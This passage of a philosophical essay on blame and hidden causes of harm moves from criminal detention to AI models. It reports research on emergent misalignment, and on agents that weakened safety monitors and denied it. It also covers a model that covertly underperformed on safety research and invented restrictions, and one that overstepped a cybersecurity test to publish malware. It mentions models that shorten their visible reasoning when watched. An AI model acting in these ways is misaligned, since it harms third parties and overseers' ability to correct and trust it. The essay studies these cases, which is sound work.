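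This argument applies to every offender, so it gives no special protection to Martin. But someone who thinks that ordinary murderers clearly deserve to suffer could accept Caruso's standard and apply it only to Martin. Caruso doesn't put a number on reasonable doubt, but many jurors would hesitate to convict Martin if there were a 5% chance that the police had the wrong man. It is not obvious why they should worry less about a 5% chance that he was never a proper target of blame. The presumption of sanity may be a sensible rule for deciding who is guilty, but it doesn't remove this worry about making him suffer.

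The danger Martin poses is a reason to protect people from him, but it doesn't show that he deserves to suffer. Even a man who was completely unable to respond to morality might kill again. If excusing Martin meant letting him go home, wrongly blaming him would no longer seem ten times as bad as wrongly excusing him, but we can excuse him and still protect people from him.

### Restraint without desert

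Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done, but he defends restraining dangerous criminals by comparing it to quarantine. Most people think that the state may sometimes quarantine someone with a serious infectious disease, even though she is usually not to blame for catching it, because others have a right to protect themselves. Pereboom argues that the state may detain a dangerous criminal for the same reason, even if he isn't to blame for his crimes.

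The comparison also limits what the state may do. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, quotes Pereboom's view that a less dangerous person should face milder restrictions, perhaps only monitoring. Doctors should try to cure the people they quarantine, so the state should try to rehabilitate the people it detains. If it can't make someone safe, it may have to hold him indefinitely, but it may not make his life any worse than safety requires. Caruso adds that, just as public health is mainly about preventing disease, the state should concentrate on preventing crime by reducing poverty, addiction and untreated mental illness. (It is hard to see how this would have stopped Martin, who had none of these problems.)

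On this quarantine model, the state can detain Martin without first deciding whether the chance of an incapacity is 34% or 5%. He has killed several people, which is enough to show he is dangerous. His capacities still matter because they affect how likely he is to kill again and which treatments might work, but they don't determine whether he deserves prison.

People could still confront Martin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pereboom would keep some ordinary practices of blame because they can protect possible victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. A prison psychologist, for example, could tell him that what he did was terrible and ask him to account for it.

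The model seems too lenient with some people whose crimes are easy to explain. The woman who poisoned her uncle now has his money and no other rich relatives, so she may be no danger to anyone. In cases like hers, Pereboom allows fines and short prison terms that would deter others. This is reasonable, but it means punishing her partly to influence other people, which is different from quarantining someone who might infect them.

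### Detention before a crime

The law professor Michael Corrado agrees with Pereboom and Caruso that nobody deserves punishment, but thinks their model is dangerous. He argues that if the state may detain people because they are a threat, it could detain people who have not yet committed a crime.

Caruso, in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, replies that the state should almost never detain someone who hasn't committed a crime if that person is competent and responsive to reasons. He argues that tests for violent tendencies are intrusive and unreliable, and that governments would probably abuse the power. He also borrows the idea that people who haven't committed a crime are entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, similar to the presumption of innocence. He allows an exception for a man who was forcibly given a drug that makes him virtually certain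 to murder someone within a week. The drug has no antidote, and the man is too strong for guards to stop. Corrado would lock him up too, because the drug prevents him from responding to reasons.

Most cases are far from this one, as the invented figures show. Suppose a new scan could identify all 10,000 people with the hidden incapacity. Even if motiveless cruelty were 50 times as common among them as among everyone else, only 50 of them would ever commit it. To stop those 50, the state would have to lock up 9,950 harmless people, and it would still miss the 99 perpetrators who don't have the incapacity. So even a perfect scan would not come close to justifying detention.

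A frightened government might abandon Caruso's safeguards, but that risk is not unique to his model. A Lawfare article examined more than a dozen kinds of preventive detention that American law already allows, and concluded that the practice is neither prohibited nor particularly disfavored in American tradition.

### Detention without end

Corrado also objects that the model would allow the state to hold someone for ever. Unlike a prisoner with a fixed sentence, a man detained for being dangerous has no release date and must wait until officials decide that he is safe. Corrado would rather use harsh treatment meant to correct offenders, within limits that the law sets in advance. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, argues that if nobody deserves punishment, there is no reason to think Corrado's system is better than quarantine. Corrado's system would also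 be hard to apply to Martin, because nobody knows what needs correcting.

Caruso accepts that his model would allow indefinite detention in rare cases, but points out that existing systems do too. One in seven prisoners in the United States is serving a life sentence or one long enough to amount to it. Caruso would set a maximum of about 20 years, with extensions only for people who are still a serious threat. Norway has a similar system. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people there in 2011, was sentenced to 21 years, which the state can extend by five years at a time if he remains dangerous. Caruso would also require the state to prove at regular intervals that a prisoner is still a threat, using evidence such as violence in prison or credible threats, and to release him if it can't.

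This is a good answer for most prisoners, but it works badly for Martin. After 20 years in prison, he may well have been polite, hard-working and never violent, but he seemed the same while he was killing people. If the state has to produce evidence of violence or threats, it will probably have to release him. If it may rely on his old crimes alone, it can hold him until he dies, and nothing he does will count in his favour. The schoolteacher's doctors could use a scan to check whether his tumour had come back, but a parole board that doesn't know why Martin killed people doesn't know what would have to change for him to stop.

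When we don't know why someone did harm, it is hard to identify the mildest restrictions that would protect people. Harold Shipman murdered his patients. If he killed because he enjoyed having a doctor's power over them, taking away his medical licence might have removed most of the danger, but if he simply enjoyed killing, he would probably have looked for victims elsewhere. Pereboom and Caruso can justify detaining such a man without settling whether he is to blame, but to decide how much freedom he could safely have, they would still need to know why he killed.

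## Which harmful behaviour of AI systems has no known explanation?

Companies that make AI systems now have a problem like that of Martin's parole board. Some of their systems have done harm, and the companies must decide how much freedom to give those systems without fully knowing why they did it. The companies have far more evidence than any parole board, but what the evidence leaves unexplained varies from case to case.

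### How training produces dispositions nobody chose

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Developers choose a huge collection of text and an objective, such as predicting the next word, and an automatic procedure rather than a person adjusts the weights until the model does well at that objective. Developers then usually train the model further by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that a grader scores highly.

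Developers choose what the model learns from and what counts as success, but they don't choose the dispositions that result. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good code or to cheat on the tests, and either would earn the reward. The company has to find out which by watching how the model behaves, and it can't watch every situation the model will meet. It can also read every one of the model's weights and still not know which ones together produce a tendency to cheat.

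### Insecure code and malicious advice

The main example of a disposition that nobody chose is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant answering requests for programming help with code that had security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

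Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither group turned malicious. The second result suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the malice. Supplying a security flaw is helpful when a teacher asks for one to show her class, but slipping one into a program that someone means to use is nasty. Strawson draws a similar distinction between treading on someone's hand by accident and doing it out of contempt.

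In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave it 44 test prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice in every area made the model broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code did. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

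The erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation for what the fine-tuning does, although the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment. Wang and colleagues got much the same result with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before the fine-tuning, that version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. It became broadly malicious only after it was trained on the bad advice.

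### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the model for a cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which researchers can match to a recognisable idea. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested these by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs.

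Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest of them seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it largely removed the malice from the misaligned models. This is the same kind of evidence as the return of the schoolteacher's urges when his tumour grew back, except that the researchers can repeat their test at will. Some misaligned models that write out their reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

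OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a persona as a type of person that a model can start to act like because of the content it was trained on. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of harmful personas. They found similar features in four open models, and strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give up to 62% misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

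This suggests a plausible history in which the model first learns from ordinary human writing how villains talk. Later training makes it act as a helpful assistant, but it can still talk like a villain. Bad advice fits a villain better than a helpful assistant, so training on bad advice about car maintenance makes the model act more like a villain on other subjects too.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring them can make the model behave well again. But many of the features that worked best for this did little to misalign the original model when researchers weakened them. Weakening the helpful assistant features may therefore contribute to misalignment, but it is probably not enough without the villain persona.

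It is also unclear whether the model changes character or stops keeping different personas properly distinct, which is called *persona-model collapse*. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model harmful fine-tuning while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as it used to when playing other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, a change of character would be enough to explain it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona theory doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it can account for everything the model does.

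Even so, emergent misalignment is no longer a fully unexplained disposition. The controls make clear why some models have the tendency and others lack it, since the models differed only in their fine-tuning. Researchers know the relevant history and a good part of the mechanism. They can't yet say exactly why the effects of the training spread so far, when a model could have satisfied it by giving bad advice only about cars. They also can't reliably predict which training will have this effect. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks where cheating earned rewards, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

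The model's reasons for recommending harm remain the most obscure part, since it gains nothing when a user robs a bank. Saying that a toxic character would recommend such a thing doesn't give the model's reason, just as calling Jessie a tyrant doesn't give her reason for punishing her son. The steering experiments show that the persona is a real cause of the behaviour and not merely a label for it, but this kind of cause is still not a reason.

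The misalignment of a model trained on insecure code proved easier to suppress than to explain. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Nobody knows of anything similar that would make Martin safe.

### OpenAI's agents

Researchers produce emergent misalignment on purpose to study it, but in October 2026 OpenAI described behaviour it had not intended to produce. During ordinary coding work, two of its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had weakened internal systems for detecting misbehaviour. One of them then wrongly denied having done so. OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, but it said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

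OpenAI doesn't know whether the reason on record is really why the two agents weakened their safeguards. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company was still trying to find out whether the models were just overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. If they had such a tendency, the instructions would only have been a pretext.

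An office worker told to clear out some old files might shred several complaints about himself and say that he was only clearing out files. If he shredded everything else of the same age, he is probably telling the truth, but if he kept all the complaints about his colleagues, he probably isn't. OpenAI could make a similar comparison by checking whether its agents stretch their instructions just as far when monitoring isn't involved. Until it has an answer, the agents' real reason is unknown, and so are the history and mechanism behind their behaviour. There may not even be a settled disposition to explain, since people and models can both do something odd once or twice.

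OpenAI knows more about another case, which it reported in November. In August, its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing less than it could on AI safety research without telling them. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company tested this with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and 16% for the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

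Astra may have been acting out of excessive caution. When OpenAI also instructed it to be careful, the gap grew by half. When the researchers excluded every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

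Two parts of Astra's training may have caused the behaviour. The first is reinforcement learning. The gap was close to zero when it began and widened during it, and in some tests one of the graders scored covert underperformance higher than either an open refusal or a complete answer. The second is a set of fine-tuning data that made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When the researchers subtracted that data's effect on the weights from the finished model, the gap disappeared. This result is not conclusive, because subtracting weights is not a normal part of training and may change other things too. In further experiments, the data alone did not account for the behaviour. OpenAI therefore knows roughly when Astra acquired this disposition and has a plausible reason for it, but hasn't established what caused it or how it works.

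### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic has offered a fuller explanation of incidents involving its own Claude models. In September 2026 it assessed four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

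In July, Anthropic treated the first three cases it found mostly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. This amounts to the plea "He didn't know". By September, the company no longer accepted that plea. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic decided that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

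The company also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to continue doing something simply because it had already been doing it. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

So Anthropic can give a reason for what Mythos 5 did. The model was trying to complete its task, and did not go beyond that aim or try to hide what it had done. A separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports the charge of recklessness. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued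 an attack even when the testers told it that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This makes it less reassuring that, in the September experiments, a plain statement that the system was real had always stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route.

However, "it was reckless" only names a trait, as "he is cruel" does, and doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more reckless than similar models. In simulated versions of the tests, it did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on. If the training had been rewarding them, they would probably have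 increased.

The company did find that leaving out some exercises it had developed probably made matters worse. These exercises set the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. The company left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later compared that version with another that had started from the same point midway through training but received more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the model averaged 5.2 at that starting point, the final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the other version averaged 2.8.

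Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. But the midpoint score was the highest of the three, so the biased reasoning was already there before the two versions separated. The exercises would have reduced it, but how it first arose is still unknown. Even less is known about the mechanism. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found only weak hints that the model may have registered that the systems were real while describing them as simulated.

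### Better records than a childhood

People know about Robert Harris's childhood largely from his sister's memories and a few officials. Nobody could go back to when he was ten, raise him again with kind foster parents, and see whether he still became a murderer. Anthropic did something quite like this when it trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same point. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for other incidents. OpenAI could also measure how Astra's behaviour changed at successive stages of its training.

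These records make a model's history much easier to investigate, but they don't explain its behaviour. If someone had filmed every minute of Martin's childhood, psychologists would still have to work out which minutes mattered, and perhaps none of them mattered much alone. Training consists of an enormous number of small adjustments. Companies also change many things at once between models, which made it hard for Anthropic to compare its own. The best evidence comes from repeating the training with a single change, as Betley and colleagues did with their controls, but a company has to know what to change, and training a large model repeatedly is expensive.

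### Whether a model can explain itself

Shipman and Paddock died without explaining why they killed. Many AI models write out pages of reasoning as they work and will answer questions about it afterwards, but their accounts may be wrong. Anthropic admitted that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Mythos 5's answers depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinarily, but 27% of the time when told its reply was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually took back the admission. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, when questioned, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

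A model's written reasoning can also omit important information. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra can sometimes alter or shorten its visible reasoning when it has information that someone is monitoring it.

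These accounts still deserve some attention. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* cites research in which models' ratings of themselves rose and fell with how misaligned they were. One of the other Claude models in Anthropic's incidents conceded at least some bias every time the researchers suggested it was biased. Researchers have the most experience interpreting models' written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its other methods.

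But a model can describe its disposition correctly without knowing the reason for it. Harris told his sister that he had taken the road to hell, which was true enough but didn't explain why he had taken it. To test a stated reason, researchers can change the circumstances it refers to and see whether the behaviour changes too. Mythos 5 kept justifying its actions by describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic therefore reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With the signs, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the signs.

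## Can such an AI system itself be blamed?

Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was reckless sounds like an accusation. If a security contractor had done the same, his employer would be angry and expect him to be ashamed. Anthropic instead took the objective attitude and investigated the model. But people can take that attitude towards responsible adults too, so the investigation doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 was to blame.

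### The case for managing machines

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that the objective attitude is the right one towards all existing AI systems. (A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame.) He thinks a harmful machine is exempt from blame rather than excused, because it is the wrong kind of agent to blame. Anger at a self-driving car that hits someone is natural, but in his view it isn't fitting.

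Tollon considers each of Shoemaker's three forms of responsibility. He rejects attributability because he thinks that machines care about nothing and that any values they seem to have come from the people who designed and deployed them. As for answerability, a machine may be able to report what led to its output, but Tollon thinks this explains the output without justifying it, since a justification has to appeal to standards outside the system, such as the law. Accountability requires the ability to weigh other people's interests and see one's actions from their point of view. Tollon says AI systems can do neither, and compares them with psychopaths.

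Tollon wrote a few months before ChatGPT came out, and his claims about justifying and weighing have dated, at least on the surface. In the blog post *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy points out that language models now weigh the interests of everyone involved when they help a user with a personal conflict, and often use moral reasoning to decide whether to refuse a request. Tollon could reply that they only produce the kind of text that people write when they weigh interests. That may be true, but he would need to argue for it separately.

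### The taxi that doesn't stop

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, disagree with Tollon about attributability. They describe a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would delay him, his passengers aren't looking, and nobody will find out, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, registers the same facts and does the same thing. Travis is plainly ruthless. If his indifference to the man's life is enough to make him blameworthy, it is hard to see why the same indifference wouldn't make Tesber blameworthy.

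Their theory comes from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. An agent is blameworthy for an act if what explains it is either an intrinsic desire for something bad or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good. An intrinsic desire is one that doesn't depend on any more basic desire. Tesber is therefore blameworthy if three things are true:

1. It can have intrinsic desires.
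2. It has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
3. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.

The first claim is less strange than it sounds. On many theories, a desire is just a state that plays a certain role in producing behaviour. Tesber does whatever it calculates will increase profit, and not for the sake of any further goal, so on these theories it desires profit. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves connect desires with learning from rewards. If the sight of his partner smiling reinforces whatever dance step Louis has just made, then Louis wants people to smile at him. Many AI systems also learn from rewards. (Language models fit this theory less well, because the rewards usually come from a separate grader and stop when training ends.)

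The second claim is part of the story. The third relies on the principle that something's absence explains an event only if it could fairly easily have been present. Crops fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped. A toddler couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so Altehenger and colleagues think their theory doesn't imply that toddlers are blameworthy.

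This seems an odd reason to treat Tesber, a taxi, more severely than a toddler. Colin, the prison guard who usually restrained himself, could have held back because he had ways of controlling himself that he failed to use. Tesber would have stopped only if its manufacture or training had given it different goals. Its lack of concern helped cause the death, but it doesn't follow that Tesber could have done better. This doesn't refute Altehenger and colleagues, who claim only that the killing is attributable to Tesber. People may judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it did, but they needn't resent it, and it doesn't deserve punishment.

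In *Sinful AI*, Wilby (2023) suggests almost the reverse. He thinks we might hold an AI system answerable and accountable without attributing its acts to it, if it is sensitive to harm and can deliberate about means but gets its goals from people. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a related objection, that robots resemble manipulated people because engineers give robots their characters. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be just as ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. Their reply seems right about attributability. The objection is also weaker against a model with an unexplained disposition, because nobody chose that disposition for it.

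### What blame would be for

Blaming an AI system might do some good, whether or not the system is blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other considerations could outweigh. They mean systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on those goals in light of those beliefs.

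They give up one traditional purpose of blame, making the guilty suffer, because they don't think it is valuable and doubt that blame can harm a machine. But other purposes remain. Suppose a self-driving car puts speed ahead of safety. Pedestrians who blame it are protesting how it treats them and showing one another that they care about safety, even if the car understands none of this. Their blame may also start a useful conversation about what cars ought to do, just as people still discuss the crimes of slaveholders who are dead and can't reply.

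Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that has taken over a butler's duties but starts searching for bargains when it should be planning the staff's work. The household recognizes that the system has the wrong priorities and stops relying on it.

Most of this seems possible without blaming the machine. If a car's brakes fail because the manufacturer bought cheap parts, pedestrians can protest to the manufacturer without blaming the brakes. Someone who throws away a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high has stopped relying on it, but hasn't blamed it. Altehenger and Menges could answer that brakes and scales have no priorities to object to. This is a fair reply, but it means that blame isn't appropriate just because it is useful. There must also be something objectionable about the machine itself.

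Some philosophers take the stricter view that blaming robots is both irrational and wrong in itself. Blame is tied to resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and it is hard to imagine what forgiving a taxi would involve. This is a good reason not to resent Tesber, but a weaker reason not to call it ruthless. It is also hard to see why blaming it would be wrong in itself. Blaming an innocent person wrongs them largely because it hurts them, and Altehenger and Menges point out that this concern doesn't apply to machines if they can't be hurt.

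Blaming a machine could wrong other people, though, by helping the real culprits escape blame. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. An experiment described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* gives this some support. Participants read about real cases, such as software that put racist tags on photos. They tended to blame the AI more, and give the company a smaller share of the blame, when they thought the AI had a more human-like mind.

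Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger may sometimes outweigh the reason to blame a machine. But the danger is an effect of blaming the machine, and doesn't show that the machine is blameless. Two burglars can both be fully to blame for the same burglary, even if a jury that focuses on one goes too easy on the other.

### The hidden-cause argument for a machine

Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes backup files several times. Nobody told it to, the deletions didn't help with any task, and its developer can't find out why it made them. Someone defending the agent could use the argument meant to exempt Martin. They would claim that since no known reason or history explains the deletions, a hidden cause must explain them. They would then claim that this cause left the agent unable to answer to moral demands, so it isn't accountable.

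In Martin's case, this argument was mistaken because a cause in his brain was not necessarily a defect. The same mistake is possible here. Something in the agent's weights certainly produced the deletions, but that alone doesn't show that the weights are defective. Something in them also makes the agent refuse to write a bomb threat, and nobody can fully explain that either.

It is also less clear what counts as a defect in a model than in a human brain. Doctors know roughly how a healthy brain works, so they can say that a tumour is a defect. If a model cheats because cheating earned rewards in training, the training procedure worked as designed. Developers could call any unwanted disposition a defect, but then "defect" would only mean "unwanted".

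So the argument works no better for the agent than for Martin, but its conclusion may still be true. Nobody is entitled to assume that a model is able to respond to moral demands. People could start with that assumption about Martin, since he was an adult with friends and a steady job, and his defender had to make them doubt it.

Suppose a hospital manager thinks it 80% likely that the agent can't respond to moral demands, and that such an agent is twice as likely as a responsive one to do unexplained harm. After the deletions, her odds should rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. She already had most of this doubt before the agent deleted anything, and she should have had much the same doubt about whether it deserved moral credit for a year of careful work.

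The missing explanation makes more difference to attributability. Martin plainly meant to kill, so his killings were attributable to him whatever explains them. It is less clear whether the deletions are attributable to the agent. On the theory of Altehenger and colleagues, the agent is blameworthy only if a bad desire, or the lack of a good one, explains what it did. Nobody can tell whether the agent meets this condition without knowing why it made the deletions. It may have been indifferent to the patients or mistaken the backups for duplicates.

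OpenAI has the same difficulty with the two agents that weakened its monitoring. A tendency to evade oversight would look much more like ill will than overzealousness would. GPT-6 Astra may have held back on safety research out of excessive caution, which is nearly the opposite of Tesber's indifference.

Wilby would still blame some systems that do harm for unknown reasons. He thinks how much sympathy an agent needs to be blameworthy depends on the act. Helping a very vulnerable person may take exceptional sympathy, so a sociopath has some excuse for failing to help. But it takes hardly any sympathy to see that torture is wrong, so a sociopath who tortures someone doesn't have that excuse. Wilby concludes that the AI systems most capable of evil are partly responsible ones, which understand just enough to be blameworthy for extreme harm, rather than fully autonomous ones.

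This fits the way people react to Harris. It could also count against the hospital agent when a patient dies, but only if the agent has at least a little of the relevant capacity. A two-year-old who fires his father's gun is no better able to understand what he has done if the result is terrible.

### Discussing reasons and accepting criticism

An obvious way to look for this capacity is to talk to the agent. timfduffy thinks language models easily meet the requirement that a responsible agent can consider reasons and take them into account. Keshet (2026) disagrees in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that a language model only turns inputs into outputs according to probabilities it learned from data. He argues that its apparent thoughts about the world get their meaning from people, just as the word "fire" on an alarm is about fire only because people use it that way. He also denies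 that a model owns its outputs as commitments.

The point about probabilities isn't very strong. A complete account of a driver's brain might also leave out her reasons, but that wouldn't show she had none. The point about borrowed meaning is more plausible for a model that only writes text than for one that acts. If the hospital agent uses its representation of the network to find the backups, that representation guides the agent's actions whether or not anyone reads it.

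Keshet's point about commitments is harder to answer. A man who says that patients' lives matter and then wipes their records is a hypocrite, because he has bound himself by what he said. It is less clear that a model binds itself by what it says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if chatbots really speak, they themselves seem to be responsible for what they say, so either they don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

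Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examined whether a model stands by its reasons. Muhammad challenged one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly with an invented finding that contradicted one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. This was only one answer from one model, and many people are no better at admitting they were wrong.

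Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a more general test. He distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. A committed person may break the norm, but she is then ready to criticise herself, or at least to accept criticism, and to try to do better. A committed machine would therefore need something like artificial reactive attitudes that serve some of the functions guilt serves in people.

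Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to find a model's commitments by looking inside it, since existing methods for detecting its beliefs can fail just because a sentence contains a "not". He would instead look for a pattern in its behaviour. A committed agent changes its strategy when the limits on it change, to keep doing as well as those limits allow. For example, a surgeon who is committed to her patients' safety will ask a colleague to take over if her hands start to shake.

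By this standard, Mythos 5 seems to have been only weakly committed to staying within the limits of its cybersecurity exercise. Reminders of those limits lost much of their effect after a few steps, and a committed agent that tended to lose track of the limits would have kept checking them.

But an agent that has no commitment to a norm may still be able to respond to it. In Fleig-Goldstein's first sketch of his view, an agent that breaks a norm it has no commitment to is incompetent rather than accountable. Harris had no evident commitment to sparing the boys, so he would escape blame, which is the result Watson found absurd. Fleig-Goldstein's test is more useful when an agent passes it, because that agent would probably be able to respond to the norm.

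Accepting criticism is also good evidence of moral responsiveness only if the agent can tell which criticism is justified. There was little sign of this ability in the Claude model that conceded some bias whenever researchers suggested it. A man who apologises whenever anyone accuses him, even of things he didn't do, isn't responding to the reasons for apologising.

The company could test the hospital agent by accusing it, sometimes truly and sometimes falsely, of deleting something that patients needed. It would be a good sign if the agent checked its records and apologised only for what it did. It would be a better sign if it then asked permission before cancelling a patient's appointment, even though nobody had mentioned appointments. That would suggest it had understood what was wrong with the deletions, and had not just learned that people complain about missing files.

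After one conversation, it is reasonable to suspect that the agent is only imitating a person who understands, because it has learned from many examples of people apologising. The suspicion becomes less reasonable if the agent keeps making the right distinctions in situations unlike those examples. An actor who can pass for a doctor for an evening would still need to know some medicine to diagnose real patients correctly for years.

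Even then, the agent might understand moral demands without being able to act on them. Signs that its target was real made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it was, but no more likely to stop, although a plain statement that the target was real did stop it from continuing by its original route. Frank, the guard who held back only when the governor was beside him, behaved similarly. Both could stop for some reasons, but it is unclear whether the harm to other people was one of them.

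### Whether retraining is an answer to blame

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could change a machine. Complaints could prompt a human supervisor to alter the machine's priorities, or the machine could learn from the complaints directly. They think blaming a machine might even work better than blaming people, because a machine that had learned its lesson wouldn't act against it out of weakness or start blaming somebody else.

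That now looks optimistic. Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training produces only "shallow alignment". A model may learn to refuse certain requests but still comply when a user exploits a conflict between two of its norms, such as honesty and avoiding harm.

Even if retraining worked perfectly, the system's improvement wouldn't usually be a response to blame. Retraining might be mere training, like scolding the two-year-old who bites. Wang and colleagues suppressed a model's misalignment by training it on harmless examples, which didn't need to include any complaint about what it had done. This was more like removing the schoolteacher's tumour than persuading him that he had done wrong.

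Retraining might give a model a capacity for moral understanding that it didn't have before, just as children come to understand morality partly through praise and punishment. The model could then answer for its later conduct, but this wouldn't show that it could have responded to moral demands when it did the original harm.

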